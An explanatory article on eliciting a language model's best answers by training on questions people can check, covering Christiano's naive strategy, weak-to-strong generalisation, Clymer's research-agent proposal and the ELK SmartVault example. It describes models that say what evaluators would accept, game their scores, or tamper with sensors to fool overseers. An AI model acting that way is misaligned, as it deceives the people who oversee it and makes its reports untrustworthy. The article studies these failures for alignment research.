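# Eliciting a Model's Best Answers by Training on Questions People Can Check

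## What the method is and how it would be carried out

Elicitation, in the study of language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), means getting a model to use and state the information it already has or can work out. A model may have more information than its answers show, and the people who question it may know too little to notice. One proposed remedy is to train the model to answer correctly on questions people can check, chosen so that the training carries over to questions they cannot check. The aim is to get the model's best answer to those further questions, meaning the most accurate answer it could give from its knowledge and reasoning, whether or not it gives that answer by default.

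In mathematics, an AI model recently produced results faster than they could be checked. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated 6 October 2026, announced a large batch of results from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the batch contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation that posed roughly 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete formal proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

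Somebody has to read the remaining proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew the three within 24 hours because of errors. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated a central argument and therefore a construction that two derived manuscripts used. It also reports that the company revised fourteen other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the batch to be correct or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the more than half that lack a Lean check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

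Even a Lean proof leaves something for people to do. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. This is a real concern. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study in which a team under Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, found that the Lean code for an earlier OpenAI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, does not correspond to the paper it came with. (Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, only a different one from the paper's.)

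Mathematics is a favourable case because people can check the answers, if slowly. For a question such as how another AI system will behave once people stop watching it, there may be no way to check the answer until it is too late for a check to help.

### Why a default answer can fall short of the best one

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large amount of human text. A model with only this training continues a text the way similar texts usually do. If most people who write about a subject repeat a mistake, the model will probably repeat it too, even if it has also learned the information needed to correct it.

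Developers then usually train the model further on human approval. Raters score its answers, or pick the better of two, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works well when the raters can tell which answers are right. When they can't, a persuasive mistake may score higher than a correct answer that surprises them. This is a second, separate reason to expect the model's answers to fall short of its best, and making the model more knowledgeable does not remove either one.

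In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), proposed an experiment to illustrate the difficulty. It uses a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on English and French text but without a large collection of translations. People who know no French ask the model questions in English about a French text. They can check its answers about the meanings of words with a dictionary and its answers about grammar with a textbook, but they can't check its answers about tone, such as whether the author is angry or sad. The model must still have learned something about tone, because tone helps it predict which words come next.

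Suppose, as an illustration, that a character in the text looks at a broken window and exclaims "C'est du joli !" Word for word this is close to "that's pretty". A French speaker hears a reproach. Three things need keeping apart here:

- **What is true.** The character is annoyed.
- **What the model believes.** It has met the phrase in many quarrels, and it predicts that angry words will follow.
- **What the model says.** Asked about the character's mood, it may answer "pleased", which a reader with a dictionary would accept.

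The method aims to close the gap between what a model says and what it believes or could work out. It cannot help when the model is ignorant or mistaken, because there is no better answer to elicit, so a model's best answer can still be wrong. There is evidence that models' statements fall short in roughly the way the method targets. Peter Hase, who studies the internal workings of language models, told Filan in episode 35 of the podcast AXRP that models give plausible explanations of their decisions that do not match how they reached them, and that researchers have exposed this with tests for inconsistency. His point is narrower, since it concerns what models say about their own reasoning rather than what they say about the world.

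"Belief" may be the wrong word here, and Filan begins the same episode by asking whether models have beliefs. A person's beliefs are mostly consistent and guide what the person does. A model may give opposite answers to a question and a paraphrase of it, and it can write in the voices of people who disagree. It may also use concepts that no human uses, in which case some of what it has learned would not translate neatly into English. The method can work with a weaker definition, under which a model believes that the character is annoyed if it consistently uses that information in other tasks, such as predicting the next line of dialogue. If a model doesn't use the information consistently, it is unclear what would count as an honest report from it.

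### The procedure, step by step

The people running the training first choose the **target questions**, the ones they want answered well but cannot check. In the French case, these are the questions about tone. The trainers also decide how broad the set is and what kind of answer it requires. "Does the speaker sound angry or sad?" requires a report of something the model may already represent. "Should we reply to this letter?" requires a decision, which depends on the asker's aims as well as the facts. Christiano thought good behaviour was more likely to carry over to the target questions for reports than for decisions, because reporting is always the same task of faithfully translating the model's picture of the world into English, while no single intended behaviour covers all decisions. It also helps to ask at this stage whether the model is likely to know the answers. Good predictions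 of how French conversations continue would be some evidence that it does.

Next the trainers choose checkable questions that resemble the target ones, in this case questions about word meanings ("What does *défendre* mean in this sentence?") and grammar. These questions and their labels make up the **training distribution**, and most of the thought goes into choosing it. Questions can resemble one another in subject, form, difficulty and the kind of judgement they demand. The more of these the trainers can match to the target questions, the less far the model has to generalize.

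They also have to look for unwanted patterns that fit the training questions. If every correct answer in the training set agrees with the dictionary's first entry, then "follow the first entry" scores as well as "answer correctly", and the two rules give different answers only on phrases like "C'est du joli". The risk is greater when the unwanted pattern is a salient feature, meaning a property that the model represents strongly and so learns easily. Similarly, a training set may fail to distinguish an honest answerer (a model that reports its own best answer to every question) from a human simulator (a model that gives whatever answer its human evaluators would judge correct).

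Christiano drew the situation as a grid, an idea he took from a talk by the researcher John Schulman. Each row is a kind of knowledge and each column is a use of it.

| Kind of knowledge | Predicting the next French word | Answering questions in English |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Training covers this | Training covers this |
| Literal meaning | Training covers this | Training covers this |
| Tone | Training covers this | No training: does it follow from the rest? |

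The method relies on the uncertain assumption that training the model on five cells will also improve its answers in the sixth. The model is assumed to already know something about French tone. For the method to work, the model's ability to report what it knows must extend to a kind of knowledge it has had no practice reporting.

Somebody then **labels** the chosen questions by writing down the answers that training will treat as correct. The trainers decide who does this, what the labellers may consult and how many mistakes are tolerable. This step involves a trade-off with the previous one, because questions closer to the target questions are usually harder, and labels on harder questions contain more errors. Two careful people with a good dictionary might produce a few hundred reliable labels on simple sentences, or several thousand doubtful ones on difficult sentences.

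The model can be trained in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the labelled answer to each question more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader compares them with the labels, and the algorithm makes the answers that scored well more probable. Reinforcement learning leaves the model free to reason in its own way, which matters if it has to work out the best answer rather than simply recall it.

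Fitting a probe leaves the model as it is. A **probe** is a small classifier that people train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. In the simplest kind, *h* is the list of activations when the model reads a statement, and the probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where p is the estimated probability that the statement is true, and the labelled examples fix the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Hase gave Filan an example from image models, from work that Been Kim led at Google. Feed a model pictures with stripes and pictures without, train a classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart, and often a direction in the space of activations turns up that measures how stripy a picture is. An elicitation probe replaces stripes with truth. The trainers fit it on statements about French grammar and vocabulary that they know to be true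 or false, and later apply it to "the speaker is annoyed". What the model would say in words plays no part in the result.

In addition to training the model by examples or reward to answer the checkable questions correctly, Christiano suggested rewarding it for plausible answers on the target subject. People who cannot tell whether an answer about tone is right can still reject one of the wrong kind. For example, if the model is asked whether the author is angry or sad and replies that "en colère" means "angry", it has answered a question about vocabulary. The added reward removes such failures, but it does not by itself separate true answers from convincing false ones.

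Before anyone relies on the result, the trainers have to test the model on questions with known answers. As stand-ins for the target questions, they choose questions that are harder than the training ones or of another kind, and whose answers somebody knows but keeps out of training. In the French case, bilingual speakers can provide these answers. They help label grammar and vocabulary, withhold what they know about tone, and later grade the model's answers about tone. Such test questions are **out-of-distribution**, meaning different in kind from those the model saw in training. A test on new questions of the same kind as the training ones would show only that the model had learned to answer checkable questions.

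For such a test, Christiano recommended staying with one subject and comparing a model that had labels for it in training with a model that did not. Comparing one model's scores on tone and grammar would show little, because tone may simply be harder. He also wanted only around three to five training subjects, although models generalise better from a thousand varied ones, because the real situation offers only a few jumps to a new kind of question. He worried that success in the French example might owe less to the training than to the many honest explanations of French sentences that a model will already have seen. A cleaner test would be to have a model that plays Go or StarCraft explain the state of the game in English, as long as it had never read any commentary on the game.

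Researchers usually score answers in words by the percentage correct. For probes and other classifiers, they often report the **AUROC**, which is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

The trainers **ask the target questions** only after this. They get no score for these answers, so their confidence in them depends on how closely the stand-in questions resembled the target questions. They might act on the answers directly or treat them as one more input for people who are judging the matter by other means.

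### Three kinds of transfer

"Carrying over" covers several different feats, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

**Easy-to-hard generalisation** is improvement on hard questions after training only on easier ones with reliable labels. For example, the trainers might teach the model with sentences from a school reader and then ask it about a nineteenth-century novel. The subject stays the same and every training label is right, but the test questions are too hard for the labellers. Hase and others have studied this kind of generalisation.

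**Weak-to-strong generalisation** occurs when a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's faulty labels and becomes more accurate than the supervisor. Suppose the only available labeller is a beginner in French who gets one answer in four wrong. A model that copied the beginner perfectly would also get one in four wrong. To do better, the model must learn what the beginner was trying to do without learning the beginner's mistakes.

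The third kind is **from one subject to another**, such as from grammar and vocabulary to tone. Even if the labels are reliable and the new questions are no harder than the old ones, the model may learn a separate routine for each subject instead of treating "answer correctly" as one task across all of them.

A real application would probably need all three kinds of transfer at once. Suppose someone used the OpenAI manuscripts that have a Lean proof to train a model to judge proofs, and then wanted its honest verdict on the manuscripts that don't have one. The manuscripts without a Lean proof may be harder to formalise, and they may cluster in other branches of mathematics. Some labels might also be wrong, if a formal statement doesn't match the manuscript's claim. A good result on any one kind of transfer would leave the other two untested.

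### Measuring how much of the gap a method closes

A bare accuracy figure does not show whether a method worked. A score of 76% is impressive if the model managed 60% before and could not have passed 80% with perfect labels, and disappointing if it began at 75%. Researchers therefore often report the **gap recovered**, the share of the distance between a baseline and a fully supervised ceiling that the method closes:

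gap recovered = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The ceiling is normally the same model's score after training on correct labels for questions of the same kind as the test questions, which the trainers would lack in practice. Suppose a model answers 60% of hard questions correctly before this training, 80% after training on hard questions with correct labels, and 76% after training on easy questions alone. The share of the gap recovered is (76 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 16/20, or 80%. Zero means that training on easy questions had no effect on the score, 100% means that it worked as well as training on hard ones, and a negative value means that it made the model worse than the baseline.

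Percentages of the gap recovered often can't be compared across studies because the baselines differ. Work on easy-to-hard generalisation tends to measure from the model's accuracy before it gets any labels for the task, while work on weak-to-strong generalisation tends to measure from the weak supervisor's accuracy. If the method still reaches 76%, the ceiling is still 80%, and the labels come from a supervisor who is right 70% of the time, the gap recovered from the supervisor's baseline is (76 − 70) / (80 − 70), or 60%. If the supervisor is right 78% of the time, it is minus 100%, even though the model's answers are just as accurate.

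The measure is also unstable when the gap between the baseline and the ceiling is small. With a baseline of 78% and a ceiling of 80%, one percentage point of noise in the method's score changes the gap recovered by 50 percentage points, so the raw accuracies are worth looking at too.

A high figure for the gap recovered also does not prove that the method drew out knowledge the model already had. Labelled examples also teach the model new things. After seeing a few hundred, it may have learned some French, or what the questioners mean by "tone". Comparing the trained model with the untrained one does not separate what it learned from what it already knew. Nobody can compute the gap recovered on the target questions themselves, because the baseline, the method's score and the ceiling all require known answers.

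## The case that training on checkable questions is enough

The most optimistic view is that the procedure works more or less as it stands. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a 2021 post by Paul Christiano, describes a version so simple that he called it naive. Developers train an AI to do some job, such as making money, and also train it to answer questions about the world, using only questions that people can answer reliably. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger when somebody asks what is going on. If it expects the merger because it has inferred that the companies' executives have been talking for a month, it should mention the talks as well. Christiano wanted the AI's answers to include whatever it knows and uses in the job, but he did not need it to explain its decisions.

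He had mostly avoided this strategy in his own work, for fear that the model would learn to please its graders. But after seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, his impression was that a large fraction of the optimists among them expected smart enough models to report their beliefs honestly, given some suitable way of training them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

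1. A language model picks up the relevant knowledge while it learns to predict text.
2. Fine-tuning mostly selects among behaviours the model already has, and teaches it few facts.
3. "Answer as well as you can" is a simpler rule than any rule that breaks off where human checking ends.
4. Training tends to find simple rules that fit the data, so it will tend to find that one.

Experimental evidence supports the claims about knowledge and fine-tuning, although researchers dispute how much it shows. The claims about simplicity are mostly conjecture.

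### What the model already has

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (OpenAI, 2023) argues that a model able to write complicated code should intuitively also know whether the code does what the user asked. If so, a supervisor only has to elicit that knowledge, not teach it. This is an inference from one ability to another, and people can test it wherever they know the answers themselves. Elsewhere they have to judge by how well the model does on related tasks, as with the French conversations.

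The claim about fine-tuning is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) quotes their version, in which a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and later training teaches it which formats to use with people. The evidence is that researchers can adapt a pretrained model to complex tasks with a few examples, changes to a few of its parameters, or just a well-designed prompt. According to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), about a thousand examples can be enough, and fine-tuning mainly changes how likely the model is to use stylistic words, while its representations of meaning stay much the same.

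If this is right, trainers can teach the model about tone without labels on tone. They need enough labels of some kind to show it which of its behaviours they want, and people can check a thousand answers very carefully. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* also cites work in which training a model on new facts at this stage made it hallucinate more, that is, state more falsehoods as fact. This is a reason to leave out questions the model probably can't answer, even if people can, because a correct label on such a question may teach the model to sound sure when it is guessing.

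Critics reply that on many tasks a model's score keeps rising through a great deal of fine-tuning, which would be odd if the model had the ability from the start. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* attributes part of the dispute to loose definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities". The dispute matters because if a model needs long practice at discussing tone before it does so well, no amount of training on grammar will replace that practice, and the trainers have no labels for tone with which to provide it.

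This evidence also falls short of what the optimists need. A chatty style is easy to select because every training example shows it. But the trainers chose examples that people can check, so none of them shows honesty about something people can't check. The model has to generalize to such honesty from the examples it sees, so the optimists need an argument about which patterns are simple.

### Why honest answering might be the simplest rule

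Take the French case again, and compare two rules the model might learn. Rule A is "give your best answer". Rule B is "give your best answer to questions people can check, and on other questions say whatever sounds good". The two score equally well on grammar and vocabulary, so the labels can't decide between them. But B needs everything that A needs, plus some way to recognise the questions people can't check, plus a second way of producing answers. Measured in bits,

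length(B) = length(A) + length(test for checkability) + length(second behaviour).

A learner with the textbook preference for short rules gives each rule a weight of 2^(−length). If the two additions together make B 20 bits longer than A, A gets 2^20, or about a million, times the weight of B.

The 20 bits are an invented figure, and nobody has measured the length of either rule in a real network. "Give your best answer" is short in English, but to follow it the model has to translate its internal representations into words, and that translation could be long. Christiano stated the optimists' position as a hope that some simple translation exists. The researcher Rohin Shah, whose *Alignment Newsletter #158* (2021) covered the post, wrote that answering as well as you can "feels like a much simpler way to give correct answers". The evidence for this is still only intuition. The calculation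 above also compares honest answering only with versions of itself that have an added exception. "Say what a human would say" contains no exception and may be just as short, and the opponents' case starts from that possibility.

Training may not find the simple rule, since stochastic gradient descent, the usual algorithm for adjusting the weights, does not explicitly select for simplicity. Still, networks trained this way usually do well on new examples of a familiar kind, even though countless other functions would fit the same training data, so the process must favour some functions over others. Optimists think that it favours simple ones, and that it still does so when the model has to answer a new kind of question. EleutherAI, a research group that has repeated some of OpenAI's experiments, reports a related idea, based on salience, that a pretrained model readily learns tasks it already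 represents strongly.

OpenAI's summary of its 2023 work, *weak to strong generalization*, treats it as an open question whether a strong model will follow its supervisor's intent or copy the supervisor's errors. One encouraging sign is that fine-tuning on generic anti-deception data was among the best techniques tested on lying models in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025).

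Neural networks often fail on unfamiliar data, but optimists can fairly reply that many of these failures occur because the network lacks the ability to handle the new input. Here the model can already handle the new subject, so only the habit of reporting its best answers has to carry over, which is a weaker requirement.

A model's training text contains far more honest explanations of French sentences than convincing bluffs about them, which may also help. The text can't help in this way on subjects that no human has ever explained, and many of the questions people most want to ask are about such subjects.

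### Rewarding plausible answers where nobody has correct ones

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, also from 2021, Christiano guessed that even in the French case, a model trained only on labeled answers about grammar and vocabulary would fail on questions about tone. He thought success was much more likely if the trainers also rewarded plausible answers about tone, and he put the chance of a strong positive result at around 50%.

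A claim such as "The word *fin* suggests that the author is more likely sad than angry" would earn this extra reward, and the grader wouldn't need to know whether it is true. Graders can then make the test harder to pass by comparing the tone the model claims with the sentence's literal meaning, or by asking about the same construction in several contexts and checking whether the answers agree. They can also have the model explain in English what gives a sentence its tone and apply the explanation to English sentences, which they can judge.

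Christiano hoped that enough of these checks would rule out every model except those that tell the truth and those that bluff extremely well. A bluffer would have to keep up a consistent false story about tone while answering truthfully about everything else. Telling the truth throughout might be simpler. This is the same simplicity argument as before, but now the checks have ruled out most of the competing rules.

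Jonathan Uesato, a machine-learning researcher, objected in the replies to the post (*All of Jonathan Uesato's Comments + Replies*, LessWrong). He wrote that researchers already know that training a model to be plausible makes its answers plausible. If honesty doesn't carry over from the labelled subjects by itself, the added reward should make the answers much more convincing but only somewhat more correct. He worried that it would end up "masking the problem without addressing the root cause".

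Christiano and Uesato disagreed about which ways of answering would pass the checks. Christiano thought that honesty would be one of several isolated possibilities, with few others close to it. Uesato expected a continuous range, from complete honesty to coherent answers that are often wrong. Christiano doubted that a model could easily fall in the middle of that range, because staying coherent under questioning takes a lot of work and more or less requires the model to understand what people mean by the words. He also denied that anyone had run the relevant experiments, since careless raters in earlier studies hadn't checked coherence carefully either, and nobody had asked a model several questions about one text to see whether the answers agreed. Uesato granted that nobody had really tried, but he thought that the many failures of researchers who had half tried were still some evidence.

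Another participant in the discussion asked how to interpret an unclear result. In the hypothetical case, one model gets correct labels on tone and another gets only the plausibility reward. Both give incoherent answers 10% of the time. The model with labels gives coherent but wrong answers another 10% of the time, and the other model does so 17% of the time. The first is therefore right 80% of the time and the second 73%, and the second model's extra mistakes are all ones that a reader who doesn't know French would not notice. Christiano said he would tentatively count that as a negative result.

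Uesato's worry seems at least partly right. Before plausibility training, a model that has failed to generalise may give silly answers about tone, which trainers can recognise as a sign of the failure. Plausibility training removes that sign even if the model still fails to generalise. Trainers who use this reward therefore depend more on test questions with known answers that were kept out of training.

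### Training for truth-seeking

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, applied the same hope to research in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). Many AI companies plan to have AI do much of the work of AI safety research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two alignment researchers, had objected to this, and Clymer sums up their objection as "garbage in, garbage out". The argument is that people want the help because they don't know how to do the research, so an AI that learns from their judgements will return their own mistakes in polished form. Grading research is easier than producing it, but perhaps not by enough to avoid this problem. Clymer recalls that in 2021 people could follow Yudkowsky and Christiano's debate about how fast AI would take off and still have no idea who was right.

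His way round this is to grade how the AI forms its beliefs. A grader may be able to see that an agent ignored a piece of evidence without knowing the right conclusion. This stretches the idea of a checkable question, since what people check is the reasoning and the answer may remain unknown. Clymer compares graders to sweepers in curling, who steer a moving stone without touching it. The training would go as follows:

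- Developers give agents research questions and score them on criteria such as how they update on evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties.
- They pick topics on which the graders have no strong views. "How will student loan policies affect university enrollment?" is suitable, and "should guns be legalized?" is not, because graders might simply reward agents for agreeing with them.
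- They train several agents under slightly different conditions, to form what Clymer calls a parliament of advisors.
- They put an important question to the parliament, such as whether to deploy a new model. The agents do the equivalent of many months of human research and debate, and return a combined answer.

By Clymer's standard, the developers should defer to the agents if the agents reach better conclusions than the developers would have reached by themselves, even if those conclusions are imperfect. Meeting this standard takes more than being useful. One reply to his post noted that AI can speed up research without being fully competitive with human researchers, but that it must be fully competitive before developers defer to it.

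Clymer suggests testing whether the training has worked by holding out data from after 2020. The developers could then see whether the agents make superhuman forecasts of what happened next, and whether they discover the key results of major research fields. For alignment itself, they could withhold the research of 2020 to 2025 and see how much of it the agents find. These tests are appealing because the questions were hard when they were new and have answers now. The forecasts are the more reliable test because they can be checked against what happened. Judging the discoveries depends on researchers to decide what counts as a key result, and they may share the graders' blind spots.

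The test would be expensive. A developer probably could not use an existing model, because the later material has to be missing from everything the agents learned from, including their original training text. Another reply raised the harder problem that agents may behave differently on original research if they can tell it apart from work that people already know how to evaluate. Keeping them from knowing the difference could mean withholding so much information that they become poor researchers.

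Clymer also expects to be persuaded himself. He imagines an agent that has read his blog posts, convinces him that he is wrong about something, and then mentions that it has twenty more items on its list. A persuasive agent could have much the same conversation using bad arguments, so the forecasts should count as stronger evidence.

Clymer sees three problems with his proposal. One is that training on easy tasks may not carry over to hard ones, so an agent might be like a student who can manage a one-month project but not a ten-year discovery. This doesn't trouble him much, since an agent whose abilities stop there is not yet catastrophically dangerous. He is more concerned that the abilities will carry over and the honesty won't. An agent could learn more about the minimum wage than any economist and then tell politicians whatever suits the ideology of the day, which would be consistent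 with having learned to make its reasoning look good to people. He thinks honesty will carry over if the agents start out doing their work about as earnestly as people do and can stay that way. For example, they might monitor one another using lie detectors and report any slippage they can't fix.

**Graders may also pass on their biases.** A conservative grader with no particular opinion on the minimum wage may still give higher marks to reasoning that leads towards small government. Clymer replies that the agents only have to do better than people, who are biased too. As a baseline, developers could train agents to imitate the most reasonable people of every ideological background, then let these imitations research and debate for a long time. Trusting the imitations would be at least as good as trusting those people, to the extent that the imitations are faithful. But a critic in the replies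 remarked that anyone who could make faithful imitations would have pretty much solved alignment already.

Finally, **the agents may be misaligned**, with aims that their developers did not intend. An agent that wants human approval will seem to seek the truth only as long as true answers earn the most approval. Clymer calls this the main weakness of the proposal and says that developers still need research advances to rule it out. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* speculates that current systems already try to appear successful, possibly at the expense of other objectives. Clymer therefore claims only that training on gradable questions is enough for an agent that already intends to do its job, and he relies on other methods to establish that intent.

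### What this view predicts

Optimists should expect a model to start making mistakes where its own knowledge ends. If the model has instead learned to say what people would accept, its mistakes should start where the evaluators' knowledge ends. These limits usually differ, so an experimenter can test the model on questions that fall between them. In the French case, these would be sentences whose tone the English-speaking evaluators confidently misjudge, but which a copy of the model gets right after training on correct labels for tone. A model trained only on labels for grammar and vocabulary should also get these right if the optimists are correct, and should repeat the evaluators' mistakes if it has learned to imitate them.

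The optimists should also expect such a model to come close to the copy with labels on tone. Uesato, who put his hopes in methods that help people supervise more directly, thought this very unlikely. He predicted that the model would give more plausible but wrong answers than it would under direct supervision. The two sides also disagree about plausibility training. Christiano's hope depends on correctness rising along with plausibility, while Uesato expected correctness to lag well behind.

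Christiano was sceptical of explaining away a failure by saying that larger models will generalise better. The experiment uses subjects that the model can already handle, and he saw little reason for its reporting to improve merely because it is smarter. Anyone who believes that larger models will do better should at least expect the gap to shrink steadily as models grow. A success with a weak model would not settle the matter either. Christiano did not expect systems like GPT-3 to learn to tell people what they want to hear, but he thought that this would eventually become a severe problem. If such systems did generalise well, he would lean towards seeing this later problem as the main reason for pessimism.

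## The case that it teaches a model to say what people would accept

The main objection to the method is that "say what a human would say" is also a short rule with no exceptions, and a model that follows it will answer every checkable question correctly. The trainers label only questions that people can answer reliably. On those questions, the model's best answer is also the answer people would accept, so a model that answers honestly and one that imitates human answers earn identical scores. The two differ only on questions where people would be mistaken or fooled, which the trainers left out because nobody could label them. Selecting questions more carefully therefore removes more of the examples that could distinguish the two models.

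In the French case, an honest answerer replies that the character at the broken window is annoyed. A human simulator works out what an English speaker with a dictionary would conclude from "C'est du joli !" and wrongly replies that the character is pleased. It does so even though the labels were all correct and the model had the information it needed, and the problem did not show up in its training scores.

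### From a naive strategy to a guarded diamond

Christiano described both behaviours in *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, calling the honest answerer the "intended policy" and its rival the "instrumental policy". Under the instrumental policy, the model gives whatever answers earn a good score, which can mean more than predicting what people would say. Changing the scoring therefore does not get rid of it. If graders judged the model's answers instead of writing labels, for example, the instrumental policy would be to write answers that graders like. The model doesn't need a further goal, such as gaining influence, and Christiano often had in mind a model for which gaming the score was an end in itself.

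*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) then made this the centre of a research problem, usually called ELK. The problem is to get a model to report what it knows about things that are hidden from the people asking.

Their running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. An AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera will show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The part of the AI that makes the predictions must have information about the tampering, because otherwise it could not predict the video correctly.

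The developers therefore add a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on scenes where people can be sure what happened, for example because a weak AI was running the vault and any tampering was obvious. Then they ask it about scenes that nobody can follow.

To make a precise comparison between ways of answering, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities for how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". An honest reporter, or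 direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's points and picks the matching value in the person's net. A human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

About six months before that report, Christiano had given a formula for what an idealised person would answer, in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*:

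HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

Here q is the question, ω is what the person observes, s is a possible history of the world, and O(s) is what someone would observe if s were the actual history. The person considers every history that would produce ω, judges how probable each one is, and answers on that basis. A good enough fake diamond produces the same ω as a real one, so the human simulator must give the same answer in both cases, however much information the predictor has about the difference.

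### Why training might favour the simulator

Even a tie between the two would be worrying, because the trainers would not know which behaviour they had got. Christiano also gave reasons to think the simulator may have an advantage.

The AI may already have most of what a simulator needs. An AI that makes money for its owner probably has to predict people, and it can use the same machinery to predict what an evaluator would say. An honest answerer may need new machinery to put the AI's conclusions into words. This worry seems especially relevant to language models, which first learn to predict what people write. Christiano and colleagues put less emphasis on it, because a reporter that built its own model of people from nothing might still be simpler than a direct translator. In that case, keeping the reporter away from the predictor's knowledge of people would not help.

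The simulator can end up simpler than the translation, even though it contains a whole model of a person. Christiano and colleagues granted that the translation looks simpler at first, since it only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms. But the translation can get longer as the AI grows, because its length depends on how the AI represents the world. The simulator's length depends on how people think, so it stays the same. A predictor might represent a room as molecules, atoms or physical fields, and each step down makes it harder to define "how many people are in the room" in the predictor's terms. At some point the translation becomes longer than the model of a person, and a preference for simple rules then selects the simulator.

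Christiano and colleagues admitted that this example is not very realistic and that the translation could not keep growing forever. They thought large language models might mostly use the same concepts as people, but also that some of the models' thinking might be quite alien. If the concepts are mostly shared, this objection does not refute the optimists' simplicity argument.

The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. If a mistake is predictable, a human simulator will match the wrong label and score better than an honest answerer.

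### What twenty wrong labels are worth

As an illustration, suppose that there are 1,000 labelled questions and that 20 of the labels are wrong in ways that a human simulator predicts. Model each behaviour as matching any given label with probability 0.98 and missing it with probability 0.02. The simulator matches all 1,000 labels. The honest answerer matches 980 and misses 20. The 980 labels that both of them match cancel out, and the data favour the simulator by

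(0.98 / 0.02)^20 = 49^20, or about 2^112.

Each wrong label adds about 5.6 bits of evidence for the simulator. A learner that weights each rule by 2^(−length) will still favour the honest answerer only if its rule is at least 113 bits shorter than the simulator's. If none of the labels are wrong, the ratio is 49^0 = 1, so the data favour neither behaviour and the choice depends only on the learner's prior.

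The result depends heavily on the assumption that the simulator predicts the labellers' mistakes. If the labellers sometimes click the wrong box at random, both behaviours miss those labels and neither gains an advantage. The simulator also loses some of its advantage whenever it misjudges the labellers. If it misses k correct labels that the honest answerer matches, the ratio becomes 49^(20 − k), and at k = 20 the advantage is gone. A weak model that predicts its labellers poorly may therefore score better by being honest, while a stronger model trained on the same labels may not.

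*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay for general readers, goes further and treats a single wrong label as enough to teach a model to say what people believe. In its example, people train a model to answer that nothing happens when you break a mirror, rather than that you get seven years of bad luck. If the trainers get even one answer wrong, "tell the truth" no longer fits all the labels, but "tell what the human questioner thinks is the truth" still does. If they make no mistakes, both rules fit, and according to the essay the AI would choose between them "for inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip a coin." In the calculation above, one wrong label shifts the odds by a factor of only 49, so a learner that strongly favoured honesty beforehand would still favour it.

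Even correct labels can favour the simulator if training rewards the model for reproducing them exactly. One labeller might always write "the room is empty" where another would write "nobody is there". A model that predicts the labeller's wording scores higher than one that predicts only whether anyone is in the room. To avoid this, Christiano and colleagues suggested comparing the model's answer with an alternative and penalising the model only if its answer is unambiguously worse. They would also train an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be wrong, so that people withhold a verdict in doubtful cases. People could do this often, as long as enough confident verdicts remained.

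### Attempts to tell the two apart

Trainers could also look for questions that fool most people but not the person who writes the labels. In the vault, a trusted operator could try to trick the observers and then label the scene herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and declares the diamond safe. A model that simulates this observer gets the question wrong, while one that answers honestly gets it right.

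Christiano and colleagues found that their own proposal could fail if the model simulated a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This simulator would do as well as an honest answerer on everything the operator could devise, and would fail only when the AI exploited something that no human understands, such as an obscure property of transistors. If AI assistants taught the operator more, the model could simulate someone who had learned the same things. Some facts might still be out of reach, because training a network to predict something may take much less compute than finding an explanation that people can follow. They imagined a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, that takes far less compute to train than a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does.

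These replies work because every label comes from somebody's understanding, which a model could learn to simulate. Better labels still help because they rule out the easier simulators, and a model that simulates a very thorough investigator would be right about many more questions than one that simulates a casual observer.

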